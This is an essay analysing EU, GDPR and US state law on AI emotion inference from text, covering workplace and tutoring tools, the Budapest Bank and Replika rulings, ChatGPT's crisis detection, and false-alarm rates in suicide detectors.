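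*How Walmart, Delta, Chevron and Starbucks are using AI to monitor employee messages* (CNBC, 2024) describes Aware, a US company whose software analyses what staff write on services such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. Aware's customers also included Nestlé and AstraZeneca, though some customers may not have used it to track mood. One of its tools measures sentiment and "toxicity", so employers can see how staff in a particular age group or region are reacting to a new policy. Aware's chief executive said that this tool couldn't flag individuals by name, but that a separate tool for investigations could.

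Reporting only group figures reduces the risk to individuals. A vendor could also argue that Article 5(1)(f) doesn't apply to group figures, because it refers to the emotions "of a natural person" and a department isn't a natural person. But the software still has to score individual messages to calculate an average, and in a team of four the average reveals a lot about individuals.

The insurer's tool could still be a high-risk system. Point 4(b) of Annex III covers systems intended "to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers, and systems for decisions on promotion or dismissal. A tool that produces a weekly frustration figure for each employee fits this fairly well. If managers received the scores by name, the vendor would find it hard to argue that its product monitors well-being without evaluating anyone. Scoring individuals is also profiling, so the vendor couldn't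 use the exemption for minor tasks.

From December 2027, high-risk status would give the staff some protection. The insurer would have to tell them and their representatives about the tool before using it, and assign competent people to oversee it. If the insurer relied on the scores for a decision that seriously affected someone, such as a dismissal, that person could ask for an explanation.

The vendor would have to state the tool's accuracy, but a benchmark score that measures agreement with strangers' labels would probably suffice. None of these duties would stop the insurer from inferring frustration.

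The GDPR already requires the insurer to have a lawful basis for processing the messages, and consent is a doubtful basis between an employer and its staff. The insurer probably also has to assess the risks beforehand. A platform must always make such an assessment, because the European Parliament and Council classified its automated monitoring as high-risk processing. The platform must also give the result to workers' representatives, while the GDPR doesn't require the insurer to share its assessment.

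National law may add more. In Germany, for example, a works council has a say over technology that monitors employees' behaviour.

Labour lawyers think this leaves too much uncovered. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, point out that a system can comply with data protection law and still impose unreasonable targets or excessive pressure. They cite an October 2026 survey in which 42% of small and medium-sized EU companies and mid-caps used AI or algorithmic management, and 36% named performance monitoring among their uses. These figures don't show how many of the companies infer emotions.

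Platforms arguably need stricter rules because their software often assigns work, sets pay and suspends workers' accounts, and a courier may have no manager to complain to. A claims handler usually has a human boss, stronger protection against dismissal and perhaps a works council, but also writes all day, while a courier may type only a few messages per shift. The EU has clearly banned emotion inference from text for platform workers, who include many of the workers who write least.

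### Attempts to protect all workers

The European Parliament has asked for the rule to cover all workers. Its resolution of 17 December 2025, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), calls on the Commission to propose new rules on software that manages workers. According to Parliament's own summary, the rules should prohibit processing data on workers' "emotional, psychological or neurological states", as well as their private communications and any data collected while they are off duty. The summary lists biometric data separately, so the request isn't limited to faces and voices.

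Agence Europe's *European Parliament confirms call for new European directive governing algorithmic management* reported a vote of 451 to 45, with 153 abstentions. That headline was too strong. The news service's correction the next day, *European Parliament called on European Commission for a ‘proposal’*, explained that the centre-right EPP group had removed the word "legislative". The Parliament had therefore asked only for a "proposal", which leaves the Commission more room to offer something weaker than a law.

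Any new rules would probably come through the Quality Jobs Act. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists algorithmic management and AI at work as one of five priorities. Aloisi and De Stefano write that the responsible Commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December 2026. They want the Act to ban intrusive surveillance and to keep employers responsible for software they buy.

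Even a strong proposal would take years to protect anyone. The Parliament and the national governments would have to agree on it. If it were a directive, the member states would then have to adopt their own laws, a step that has gone badly with the directive on platform work.

### A student whose tutor infers boredom

Suppose a school requires its students to practise algebra with a tutoring assistant. The assistant infers from their typed answers when they are bored, then switches to a harder problem or a different topic.

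Researchers tried to detect students' emotions from their conversations with software long before current language models. In *Automatic detection of learner's affect from conversational cues* (2008), D'Mello, Craig and colleagues used records of students' conversations with AutoTutor, a computer tutor, including how long students took to respond and how good their answers were. Their best classifier distinguished boredom from a neutral state 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Current models can infer far more from what a student writes, but a student may still give a short answer because they are bored, tired or finished.

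Schools also use commercial software to look for more serious problems. Gaggle, a US company, scans what students write in their school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence and bullying. In 2025 the Associated Press and the Seattle Times reported that a school district had accidentally given reporters almost 3,500 unredacted student documents that such software had flagged. Some were about depression or family trouble. Even when a school has a good reason to look for these things, the records it keeps could harm students.

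The Commission counts boredom as an emotion, so the text-based tutor, like the insurer's tool, is illegal under Article 5(1)(f) as worded but legal according to the Commission.

High-risk status is less certain here than for the insurer. Point 3 of Annex III covers systems for deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. It includes evaluations used to steer a student's learning, so a tutor that marks algebra and chooses the next exercise is probably high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems would then extend to its inferences about boredom.

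But boredom isn't a learning outcome, so a tutor that only explained things and adjusted its tone to the student's mood might not be high-risk. This protection would then depend on whether the product also marks students' work, which has little to do with the risk of inferring their feelings.

Students have no equivalent of the Platform Work Directive, and the Parliament's request covers only workers. Yet students may have less power than couriers, who can log off or work for a competing app, though doing so has drawbacks. A 13-year-old generally can't refuse to go to school, and few students have a union or anything like a works council to object to new software for them. If unequal power is the reason for the ban, a compulsory tutor is one of the clearest cases for applying it to text.

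The tutor can still respond to boredom by switching to a better exercise, which helps the student and is what a human tutor would do. The inference becomes dangerous when it reaches someone with authority over the student, such as a teacher who sees "disengaged" beside the student's name before deciding on a grade.

The Commission already allows emotion recognition in training if the results can't affect a grade or promotion. A similar rule for text could let the tutor adapt within a session but not store or report the inference. Article 7 of the directive is simpler and easier to enforce, but it would also forbid this helpful use.

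### Whether consumers lack power too

OpenAI can't fire an adult who uses ChatGPT at home or lower their grades. A user who dislikes how the assistant responds to their moods can switch to Claude or Gemini the same evening. On this view, the company doesn't hold the kind of power over the user that an employer or school does, so restricting emotion inference for consumers requires a different justification.

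This argument overlooks that employees can leave too. The law protects them because they may lose their income if they do, so the useful comparison is how much each person would lose by leaving. Someone who uses a chat assistant for recipes and spreadsheets would lose very little. Someone who has talked to a companion chatbot every night for a year may experience leaving as the loss of a friend. This dependence is real, and the company may profit from it, but it affects some users much more than others, so it is a better argument for special rules for companion chatbots than for a general ban.

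Stored history also makes it harder to leave, though for now probably not by much. Most of the notes researchers found in ChatGPT's older memory were mundane, and a user could repeat the important ones to a new assistant in a few minutes. Newer systems that build a profile of the user from many conversations will be harder to replace.

A courier who changes apps could lose years of good ratings, so the EU Platform Work Directive gives platform workers a right to take along data generated through their work, including ratings and reviews. The GDPR gives consumers a right to transfer data they provided themselves, but this may not include what an assistant inferred about them. Leaving a service also doesn't erase those inferences, so a user who wants them deleted has to ask for that separately.

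Secrecy is a stronger objection to the argument that users can leave. People can't leave over a practice they don't know about, or object when an assistant adapts to their mood without telling them. But a supermarket with a loyalty scheme also knows things about its customers without their realizing it. If secrecy were enough to justify a ban, it would also justify banning much ordinary commerce. Secrecy is a better reason to require companies to disclose emotion inference and let users turn off whatever can be turned off than to ban it.

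Knowing a worker's emotions gives an employer power because the employer can act on that knowledge, for example by withholding a promotion. A chat company acts on a user's mood mainly by changing what it tells or shows them. So for most adults, the case for restricting emotion inference by chat companies depends on how much influence this gives the company, and hardly at all on authority like an employer's.

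Some people outside work and education do face that kind of authority. Someone who writes to a welfare office's assistant about a late payment can't take their claim elsewhere, and may reasonably worry that sounding angry will count against them. Annex III lists systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, but it may not cover an assistant that only answers questions and logs the claimant's mood. Unequal power gives the claimant a much stronger case for protection than most ChatGPT users have, but Article 5(1)(f) protects neither, even from software that analyses their voices.

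## Two data protection decisions: Budapest Bank and Replika

An employer that scores typed messages for resentment may fall outside the AI Act's ban, but it still has to comply with the GDPR, which covers any information about an identifiable person, whether it comes from their voice, face or typing. The GDPR doesn't ban emotion inference, but it requires a company to have a legal basis for using people's data, to tell them about it and to correct errors. It has stricter rules for sensitive data, such as health information.

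This makes it the main EU law on intrusion into private life, which is the third reason behind the ban. Data protection authorities have fined two companies whose products dealt with people's feelings: a Hungarian bank that analysed phone calls and the American maker of a companion chatbot. Only the bank's case was about emotion inference.

### Budapest Bank

Budapest Bank recorded all its customer service calls. Every night, software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated each caller's emotional state. It ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and designated employees chose whom to call back and ask what was wrong. The software kept the results with the recordings for 45 days. These details come from the Hungarian data protection authority's summary, which the EDPB republished as *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of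 Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

The bank used the results to ring angry customers and find out why they were angry. It also used them to rate the work of its call handlers, according to the law firm CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI*. Another law firm's article, Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022), gives the period under investigation as May 2018 to September 2021.

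The bank didn't tell customers about the analysis, and its system couldn't exclude customers who objected. The authority found that the bank knew this when it planned and ran the system. The published summary doesn't mention what the bank told its staff.

The bank relied on its "legitimate interests", one of six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. A company that uses this basis has to show that it has a genuine interest, that it needs the data to pursue it, and that the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it. The bank had assessed these points in writing, and in a separate impact assessment it conceded that the analysis posed a high risk to customers' fundamental rights. But neither document contained anything that would reduce the risk. The bank had counted notice and a right to object as safeguards, although customers had neither.

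In February 2022 the authority fined the bank 250 million forints, about €650,000, and ordered it to stop analysing customers' emotions unless it could comply with the GDPR. The authority also said that AI results are hard to confirm and may be biased. The authority's summary describes no test of how often the software was wrong, and the breaches it found didn't depend on such a test.

The authority did not find that the bank had breached Article 9, the GDPR's rule on sensitive data. Article 9 covers biometric data only when a company processes it to identify someone uniquely, which is narrower than the AI Act's definition. The bank analysed voices to gauge moods, so the authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data. Typed complaints would have had the same status, so the authority could have made the same findings if the bank had instead run chat transcripts through an emotion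 classifier, with the same lack of notice and ineffective safeguards.

### Replika

Replika is a companion chatbot from Luka, a San Francisco company. Users can set it up as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor, and its advertised benefits include tracking mood and reducing anxiety. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked it in February 2023 after press reports about risks to children. The Garante conditionally suspended the block that June and issued its ruling in *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025).

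The ruling covers Replika as it was on the day of the block. Luka's privacy policy mentioned legal bases only in general terms and didn't connect any of them to a particular use of data. It gave no legal basis for developing the language model, for which Luka used snippets of conversations together with users' reactions and satisfaction ratings. The policy was available only in English and didn't state how long Luka kept the data.

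Luka said the service was for adults, but it asked new users only for their name, email address and gender, and had no way to turn away those who said they were under age. It added age checks after the block. In 2025 the Garante found that a child could still get past them by opening a private browsing window and entering a different email address.

The fine was €5 million, according to the Garante's *AI*, a press release from May 2025. Luka had not responded to the formal charges, but it appealed against the decision. A year later, the Garante's website still listed the appeal as pending. The Garante has opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained the model. So far it has faulted Luka only for failing to specify its legal bases, and has postponed deciding whether they were suitable.

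Replika is therefore a weak precedent on emotion inference. The Garante mentioned a possible breach of Article 9 in its 2023 emergency order, but left it out of the formal charges a year later. Luka had argued that users give explicit consent by spontaneously sharing sensitive details with the chatbot. The Garante didn't rule on that argument.

Luka also denied profiling its users or making the kind of automated decisions that Article 22 restricts. The Garante accepted the denial about automated decisions, but faulted the company's old privacy policy for telling users about their rights over such decisions, because this gave them the false impression that Luka was making some.

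### Which legal basis could cover a text assistant

Suppose a user types "I'm fine, I'll just finish it tonight" at 11:40 p.m., and the assistant answers a little more gently. The GDPR defines processing as any operation on personal data, including using it. The company therefore needs a legal basis for using the message this way, even if it keeps no record of the user's mood.

The obvious legal basis is the contract with the user, which allows processing that is necessary to provide the service. Luka relied on this basis for Replika's conversations, and it probably covers noticing a feeling in order to understand and answer a message. It's much less convincing for a saved note that the user resents a manager, because the assistant doesn't need that note to finish a quarterly report. The argument for keeping such notes is stronger for a companion chatbot, since its users expect it to remember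 that they were sad last week.

A company also has a reason to stretch the contract basis, because people have a right to object when it relies on its legitimate interests but not when it relies on a contract. If the company presents remembering users' moods as part of the service, a user who dislikes this may have to leave unless the company offers a way to turn it off.

A company that scores messages for frustration to find out where its product fails would most naturally rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis. Budapest Bank did something very similar. The company would have to tell users, give them a working way to object, and explain why it couldn't count frustrated messages without recording who wrote them. It might well succeed, since the Hungarian authority left the bank free to resume its analysis on similar terms.

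Consent is a suitable legal basis for a mood diary that an adult turns on and can turn off. The GDPR also allows processing to protect someone's vital interests, which could justify processing the data of a user in immediate danger but not routinely monitoring everyone else.

A company can't collect messages for one purpose and then freely use them for another, whichever legal basis it uses. Budapest Bank breached this rule too. The rule would restrict a chat company that wanted to search old conversations for users' moods to sell advertising.

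Article 22 will rarely matter for chat assistants. It restricts decisions that a company bases solely on automated processing and that have legal or similarly serious effects. A gentler reply has no such effect, and neither does a phone call from a bank. If an employee decides whom to call, the decision isn't solely automated either. But Article 22 would apply if an insurer's assistant, with no human involved, rejected claims from people whose messages sounded evasive.

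### When an inferred feeling becomes health data

Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveal things like someone's religion, political opinions, sexual orientation or health, unless an exception applies. This covers mental health but not emotions as such. A chat company would usually need explicit consent to process data about a user's mental health, because legitimate interests and an ordinary contract with the user aren't exceptions to Article 9.

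Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) show how easily ordinary data can fall under Article 9. The first, *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022), was about declarations of interests that a Lithuanian ethics commission published online. Some of them named the person's partner. The law firm Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* explains that readers could work out someone's sexual orientation from the partner's name. The Court held that this was enough to bring the data under Article 9, even though a name isn't sensitive in itself.

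The second case, *ND v DR* (C-21/23, 2024), arose when a German pharmacist sued a competitor for selling non-prescription medicines on Amazon without getting customers' consent to the use of health data. The CJEU ruled that the orders were health data because they could reveal someone's health "by means of an intellectual operation involving collation or deduction". The customer may have bought the medicine for somebody else, but the Court required only a certain degree of probability that it was for the customer. It added that the prohibition on processing health data applies even if the information is incorrect or the company wasn't trying to obtain it.

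A company therefore can't defend labeling someone as depressed by arguing that its classifier is too unreliable to reveal anything. Unlike Recital 44 of the AI Act, the ruling doesn't link intrusiveness to a weak scientific basis.

Neither judgment is about emotions. Applied to what a chat assistant might attribute to a user, they suggest roughly the following:

| Attribution | Health data? |
|---|---|
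| Annoyed at the manager | No |
| Exhausted tonight | Probably not, on its own |
| Lonely at times | Borderline |
| Low mood in most conversations since March | Probably |
| Possibly depressed | Yes, even if wrong |

The middle of the table is uncertain because sadness isn't an illness, but prolonged sadness can be a symptom of one. A system that saves moods with dates can therefore turn ordinary data into health data, even if it never generates the word "depressed".

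The harder problem is that the Court asked what data can reveal, not what a company has inferred from them. A capable language model could draw conclusions about many people's mental health from a year of their chats. Read literally, the ruling would make those chats health data before anyone analysed them, and nearly every assistant that keeps a history would need explicit consent. A court might avoid this by pointing out that diagnosing someone from a year of messages takes much more inference than linking a medicine to an illness. But the Court hasn't made that distinction in its judgments, and language models are making such diagnoses easier.

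Luka's argument about consent looks weak in light of the second judgment. According to the CJEU, explicit consent must be given for specific processing, and the company must first explain the characteristics and purposes of that processing accurately, fully and understandably. A user who confides in Replika hasn't received that explanation, and the privacy policy at the time was incomplete and partly misleading. Spontaneous sharing also can't count as consent to processing information about a condition that the user never mentioned and the software inferred.

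### What the pending amendments would change

The EU is negotiating changes to the GDPR in a second Digital Omnibus, separate from the one that amended the AI Act in July 2026. National governments agreed their position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the governments want to keep the current definition of personal data. They must now negotiate with the European Parliament.

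The most relevant proposal is a new exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI. According to a note by the Council of the EU, the Commission's version would apply, subject to safeguards, where a company doesn't aim to process sensitive data but some remains in the system anyway. The exception would probably cover a general assistant whose users happen to mention their depression, but it would not cover a tool designed to detect depression.

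This would partly reverse *ND v DR*, which made the company's aim irrelevant. It would also remove the awkward result that almost every chat history might need explicit consent. But companies could describe deliberate inference as incidental, and an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise. Privacy campaigners oppose the governments' position on AI, and noyb's *AI* (2026) describes it as "creating massive loopholes".

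The Commission also wanted to rewrite Article 22. The governments' first compromise dropped that change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a commentary by a network of digital rights groups.

### Accuracy, access and correction

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. This standard is hard to meet for inferred emotions. In Li and colleagues' study, writers disagreed with most of the emotions that models attributed to them. A company that stored such attributions as facts would hold many false statements about people.

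It could instead store "the classifier rated this message 0.7 for resentment", which stays true even if the user was only tired. This is more honest, but it could also be used to keep a misleading label indefinitely. Under the GDPR, accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, which should prevent the worst abuses. If managers use the score to decide how an employee feels, it matters whether the employee actually feels that way.

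Records of emotions also go out of date quickly. Someone who shouted at Budapest Bank about a fee was probably not still angry 45 days later, when the software's record expired. Companies can hardly keep a record of someone's mood up to date, so the practical way to comply is to delete it soon.

People have a right to see the data a company holds about them and to have errors corrected. These rights work reasonably well for an assistant's saved notes. A user who finds "struggles with stress" there can dispute it, and usually has better evidence than the company.

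If a language model represents a user as resentful only while it composes a reply, and the company never stores that attribution, there is no label to hand over or correct by the time the user asks for a copy. The company still needs a legal basis for processing the user's messages and must still be open about what it does with them. In practice, the user's best remedy is to correct the assistant during the conversation.

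A feeling nobody recorded can't turn up in a personnel file, which makes this less worrying than it sounds. But most assistants keep the conversation, and anyone who has the transcript can infer the feeling again later with a better model. Deleting the labels while keeping the messages therefore protects users very little, though a company might claim otherwise.

### Whether noticing a feeling is an intrusion

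The call handlers at Budapest Bank could hear when a customer was angry, and nobody thinks this invaded the customer's privacy. People read each other's feelings in every conversation, and someone who writes to a colleague expects the colleague to notice irritation. If a chat assistant notices feelings about as well as a human stranger would, it's hard to see what it learns about users that they haven't already revealed.

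This is a good argument for an assistant that reads a message, adjusts its answer and keeps nothing. But Budapest Bank did several things that its call handlers did not do when they listened to customers.

Budapest Bank's system kept a record of customers' emotions. A human call handler might well type "customer upset" into a file too, but people already object when humans do this systematically. Employees would be alarmed if their manager kept a dated diary of everyone's moods, even though noticing that someone is in a bad mood is just paying attention.

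It also analysed every call. No supervisor had time to listen to them all, which used to give customers some protection. Scale makes comparison possible, so it matters less to a user alone with an assistant than to a workforce. The bank had a list of its angriest customers, while each handler knew only that a particular customer was angry.

Reuse is probably the most serious of these problems. A customer who gets angry about a fee is trying to get the fee back, not to help the bank rate the employee who answered the phone. The same goes for a student whose tutoring assistant reports their boredom to a teacher.

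Finally, the bank kept all this secret. Callers knew a person was listening and could choose to calm down, but they couldn't adjust to software they didn't know about. Secrecy is the easiest problem to fix, but fixing it doesn't solve the others. If an employer announces that it scores every message, its staff may feel more watched than before.

These replies apply equally to feelings inferred from voices and from text. So does the argument they answer, since people read feelings from voices and faces at least as readily as from writing. Anyone who uses that argument to show that inferring feelings from text is not intrusive would have to say the same about inferring them from voices, which the AI Act bans at work.

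## ChatGPT's distress detection and the laws that require it

Budapest Bank was penalized for inferring its customers' feelings, but New York law requires companies that run companion chatbots to look for suicidal thoughts in what users write, and they can be penalized if they don't. California and China have similar rules. OpenAI was already checking ChatGPT conversations for signs of crisis before any of the three laws took effect.

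Anyone who wants to restrict emotion inference from text has to account for distress detection, since few people would want an assistant to ignore a suicidal user to protect their privacy.

### How ChatGPT looks for users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. The update deals with three problems: psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance, meaning an attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations. For each, OpenAI wrote a detailed guide to what such conversations look like and which replies are good or bad. Outside clinicians reviewed the guides, which OpenAI used to train the model and to estimate how common the problems were.

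| Sign | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The 0.15% of users includes only those who gave explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The share of users who show any sign of suicidal thinking is therefore probably higher. OpenAI warns that all these estimates could change substantially as its methods improve.

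When the model recognises such a conversation, it should reply calmly and point the user towards other people. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user would rather talk to AI than to real people. The model thanks the user, explains that it is there to add to what people offer, and asks what makes talking to it easier. In another, a user believes that aircraft are inserting thoughts into their head. The model tells them that no aircraft can do that, suggests a calming exercise, and gives the US crisis line number.

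ChatGPT also moves sensitive conversations to safer models. Some part of the system must label a conversation as sensitive to do this, which a gentler reply doesn't require. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how ChatGPT decides which conversations are sensitive.

In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The next month it introduced parental controls that can alert parents if a teenager seems to be in acute distress, after a small team of people has reviewed the case.

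In December 2025, Anthropic announced that a classifier, a small model separate from Claude, scans Claude conversations for signs of suicide or self-harm. If it finds them, a banner with links to helplines appears. The banner shows the user that the classifier has reacted to something, whereas a ChatGPT user might not notice a change of model.

OpenAI estimates that its update to ChatGPT reduced replies that fell short of its guidelines in real conversations by 65% for mental health emergencies and for suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. On a set of hard test conversations about psychosis and similar problems, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92%. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases its existing models were handling badly. Almost any different model would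 do better on cases chosen that way, so part of the improvement comes from how the cases were selected.

Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared more than 1,800 replies and found that the newer model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones than GPT-4o. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether the same reply was desirable. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so the experts' agreement was real but limited.

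None of these figures measures how often ChatGPT recognises a user in crisis. The clinicians rated its replies, not whether the user was actually suicidal. The figures for real conversations presumably also miss some bad replies to suicidal users, because OpenAI can count those replies only if its measuring system flagged the user as possibly suicidal.

### Emotion classifiers on three million conversations

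OpenAI has been more open about how it infers feelings for research. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran 25 emotion classifiers over more than 3 million conversations.

Each classifier was a question that a language model answered with yes, no or unsure, such as whether the assistant's last message used a pet name like "honey". The system first ran five broad classifiers, for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and possible dependence. It ran more specific ones, such as whether the user was seeking support or expressing affection, only if a broad classifier detected something. This saved a lot of computing, since most conversations contained little emotion.

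The people in the main analysis spoke to ChatGPT in Advanced Voice Mode, but the classifiers processed only English transcripts, so the inference was based on text.

The researchers analysed the conversations of roughly 6,000 heavy users in detail. Most of these users almost never set off most of the classifiers, but some in the top tenth set them off in more than half of their conversations. Users who said in a survey that they considered ChatGPT a friend tended to set off the classifiers more often. This is some evidence that the classifiers detect something real, though only about 400 people had both answered the survey and talked mostly in English.

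Phang and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial, which 981 people completed. The heaviest users became more emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and socialised less. However, participants chose how much to use it beyond a daily minimum of five minutes, so the trial doesn't show whether heavy use made people dependent or dependent people used it more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot.

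Total time spent with ChatGPT predicted emotional engagement better than anything else the researchers found. If this holds up, a company could find many of the users most likely to be dependent by measuring how long they use ChatGPT. That would be much less intrusive than reading their conversations for signs of loneliness, although it would also pick out people who use ChatGPT for work all day.

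The researchers checked each classifier against only a small set of internal examples. They expected some mistakes and presented the results as patterns across users, not a precise account of individual conversations. This is a reasonable use of an imperfect classifier because errors in both directions partly cancel out in a count of lonely conversations across a large group, but nothing offsets a mistaken alert to one user's parents.

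No human reviewed the conversations, and OpenAI stored only the labels for the study. But it linked the labels to internal user identifiers to see how people changed over time, which gave it a dated record of how often each heavy user's conversations showed signs of loneliness or dependence.

### Why most alarms could be false

Without the earlier messages, "I'm fine, I'll just finish it tonight" could be an ordinary remark about a quarterly report or a suicidal person's last message. A distress detector will process many messages like this, nearly all from people in no danger.

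Suppose that 0.15% of a chat assistant's users are at risk of suicide, which is OpenAI's estimate for explicit planning or intent. Suppose also that the detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of those users, and a specificity of 99%, meaning it correctly ignores 99% of everyone else. Out of a million users:

- 1,500 are at risk, and the detector flags 1,350 of them.
- 998,500 are not at risk, and the detector flags 9,985 of them by mistake.

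The share of flagged users who are really at risk is

$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.0015}{0.90 \times 0.0015 + 0.01 \times 0.9985} = \frac{1{,}350}{11{,}335} \approx 12\%$$

About 88% of the alarms are false, even though the detector classifies nearly 99% of all users correctly. Users who are not at risk outnumber those who are by more than 600 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than there are real cases. For psychosis and mania, at 0.07% of users, only about 6% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

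The 90% and 99% are made up for the example. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, but it doesn't publish its error rates there. Its own estimates suggest that its measuring system makes fewer false alarms than the detector in the example. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of users would flag more than 1% in total, so OpenAI could not have arrived at 0.15% just by counting such flags. With a specificity of 99.86% instead of 99%, about half of the alarms would be correct.

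OpenAI's 0.15% figure measures what users write, not their risk of suicide. Some people who write about a plan will never act on it, and some who attempt suicide will never have mentioned it to ChatGPT. Even a system that identified suicidal messages perfectly would therefore misjudge some users' risk.

Whether 12% is good enough depends on what happens next.

| Response | Effect on someone flagged by mistake |
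|---|---|
| Ask how the user is doing | A slightly odd question |
| Show a helpline number | A moment's irritation |
| Move the conversation to a more cautious model | More guarded help, perhaps for no apparent reason |
| Have an employee read the conversation | A stranger reads private messages |
| Alert a parent or emergency contact | Someone close to the user wrongly believes they are suicidal |
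| Call the police | Officers arrive at the user's home |

Showing a helpline number to 11,335 people to reach 1,350 of them is clearly worth it, and probably still would be with far more false alarms. A company should therefore set this detector to catch as many real cases as it can. The main limit is that people stop reading a message that appears every time they mention a bad day.

Calling the police on the same evidence would send officers to more than seven homes for each person at risk. Such visits frighten the people inside and can be dangerous. People who heard about them might also stop telling the assistant about suicidal thoughts, so the detector would catch fewer cases. Before calling the police, the company would need both much better evidence than a single flag and some reason to think the danger was immediate.

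A second check can provide much of that evidence. If an equally accurate check were run on the 11,335 flagged users, and its errors were independent of the first detector's, it would flag 1,215 people at risk and about 100 others, so about 92% of the remaining alarms would be correct. But two classifiers that process the same text will often make the same mistake. For example, both could misclassify a novelist's suicide scene as a sign of real risk. The obvious alternative is to ask the user, as a crisis counsellor would, because the answer provides new evidence.

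Human reviewers can also help, but they can't check every flag. Phang and colleagues reported that ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users in early 2025. With that many users, the detector in the example would flag about 4.5 million people a week. Reviewers could read only the most serious cases, so software would still select which cases they saw.

### California and New York

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), bars a companion chatbot from engaging with users unless its operator has a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring a user to a crisis service "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". The operator must publish the details of the protocol on its website.

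From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they made, without identifying anyone, and describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret on its own, because a high figure could mean that many users were suicidal or that the detector often flagged users who weren't.

The law also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't define them. Clinicians usually measure it by asking patients a standard set of questions. A chatbot could do the same after a worrying message, which would be easier to defend as evidence-based than a score that a classifier computes in the background.

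People who suffer an injury because an operator violated SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is higher. An operator therefore risks a lawsuit if it fails to refer a suicidal user to a helpline, but the law has no penalty for showing a helpline to someone who doesn't need it. This encourages operators to use sensitive detectors with many false alarms, which is about the right incentive for a helpline notice.

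The law probably covers ChatGPT and similar general assistants, despite its title. It defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across conversations. An assistant that remembers past conversations and that people confide in seems to fit. The exception for productivity tools is limited to bots "used only for" such purposes. However, *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) calls it ambiguous whether the California and New York laws reach general chatbots.

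New York's law took effect in November 2025. Section 1701 of the state's General Business Law, *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025), bans providing an AI companion without a protocol for "reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm". If the system detects either, it must refer the user to a crisis service. The New York law explicitly requires detection, whereas in SB 243 that requirement follows from the duty to refer.

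General assistants are more likely to fall outside this law. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) limits an AI companion to a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. The system must remember the user, sustain a dialogue about personal matters, and ask emotional questions that go beyond a direct response to a prompt. Systems that are designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, research or technical help are excluded. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT belongs in this group, although a careful response to distress can make an assistant look more like a companion. In OpenAI's own example, the model asks the user why talking to it feels easier than talking to people.

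New York also defines "emotional recognition algorithms" as AI that interprets emotional signals in text, audio or video. The EU AI Act's nearly identical term, "emotion recognition system", covers only systems that use biometric data. New York's definition has little effect because the term only describes one kind of technology that an AI companion may use, but it shows that legislators can easily write a definition that includes text.

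### A New York bill that points the other way

In June 2026 New York's legislature passed a bill to protect minors from chatbots and sent it to Governor Kathy Hochul (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, 2026). According to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*, the bill requires age verification and prohibits features that simulate emotional relationships.

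The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) covers general assistants, because it applies to any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. It exempts customer service and research tools only if they can't respond on other topics, so ChatGPT would not qualify. The bill would take effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

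For minors, the bill bans unprompted content about the user's emotions that goes beyond a direct response. It also bans using information about a user's health, well-being or personal matters that the assistant acquired "more than twelve hours previously or in any previous user session". Adults can use these features only after the operator has checked their age.

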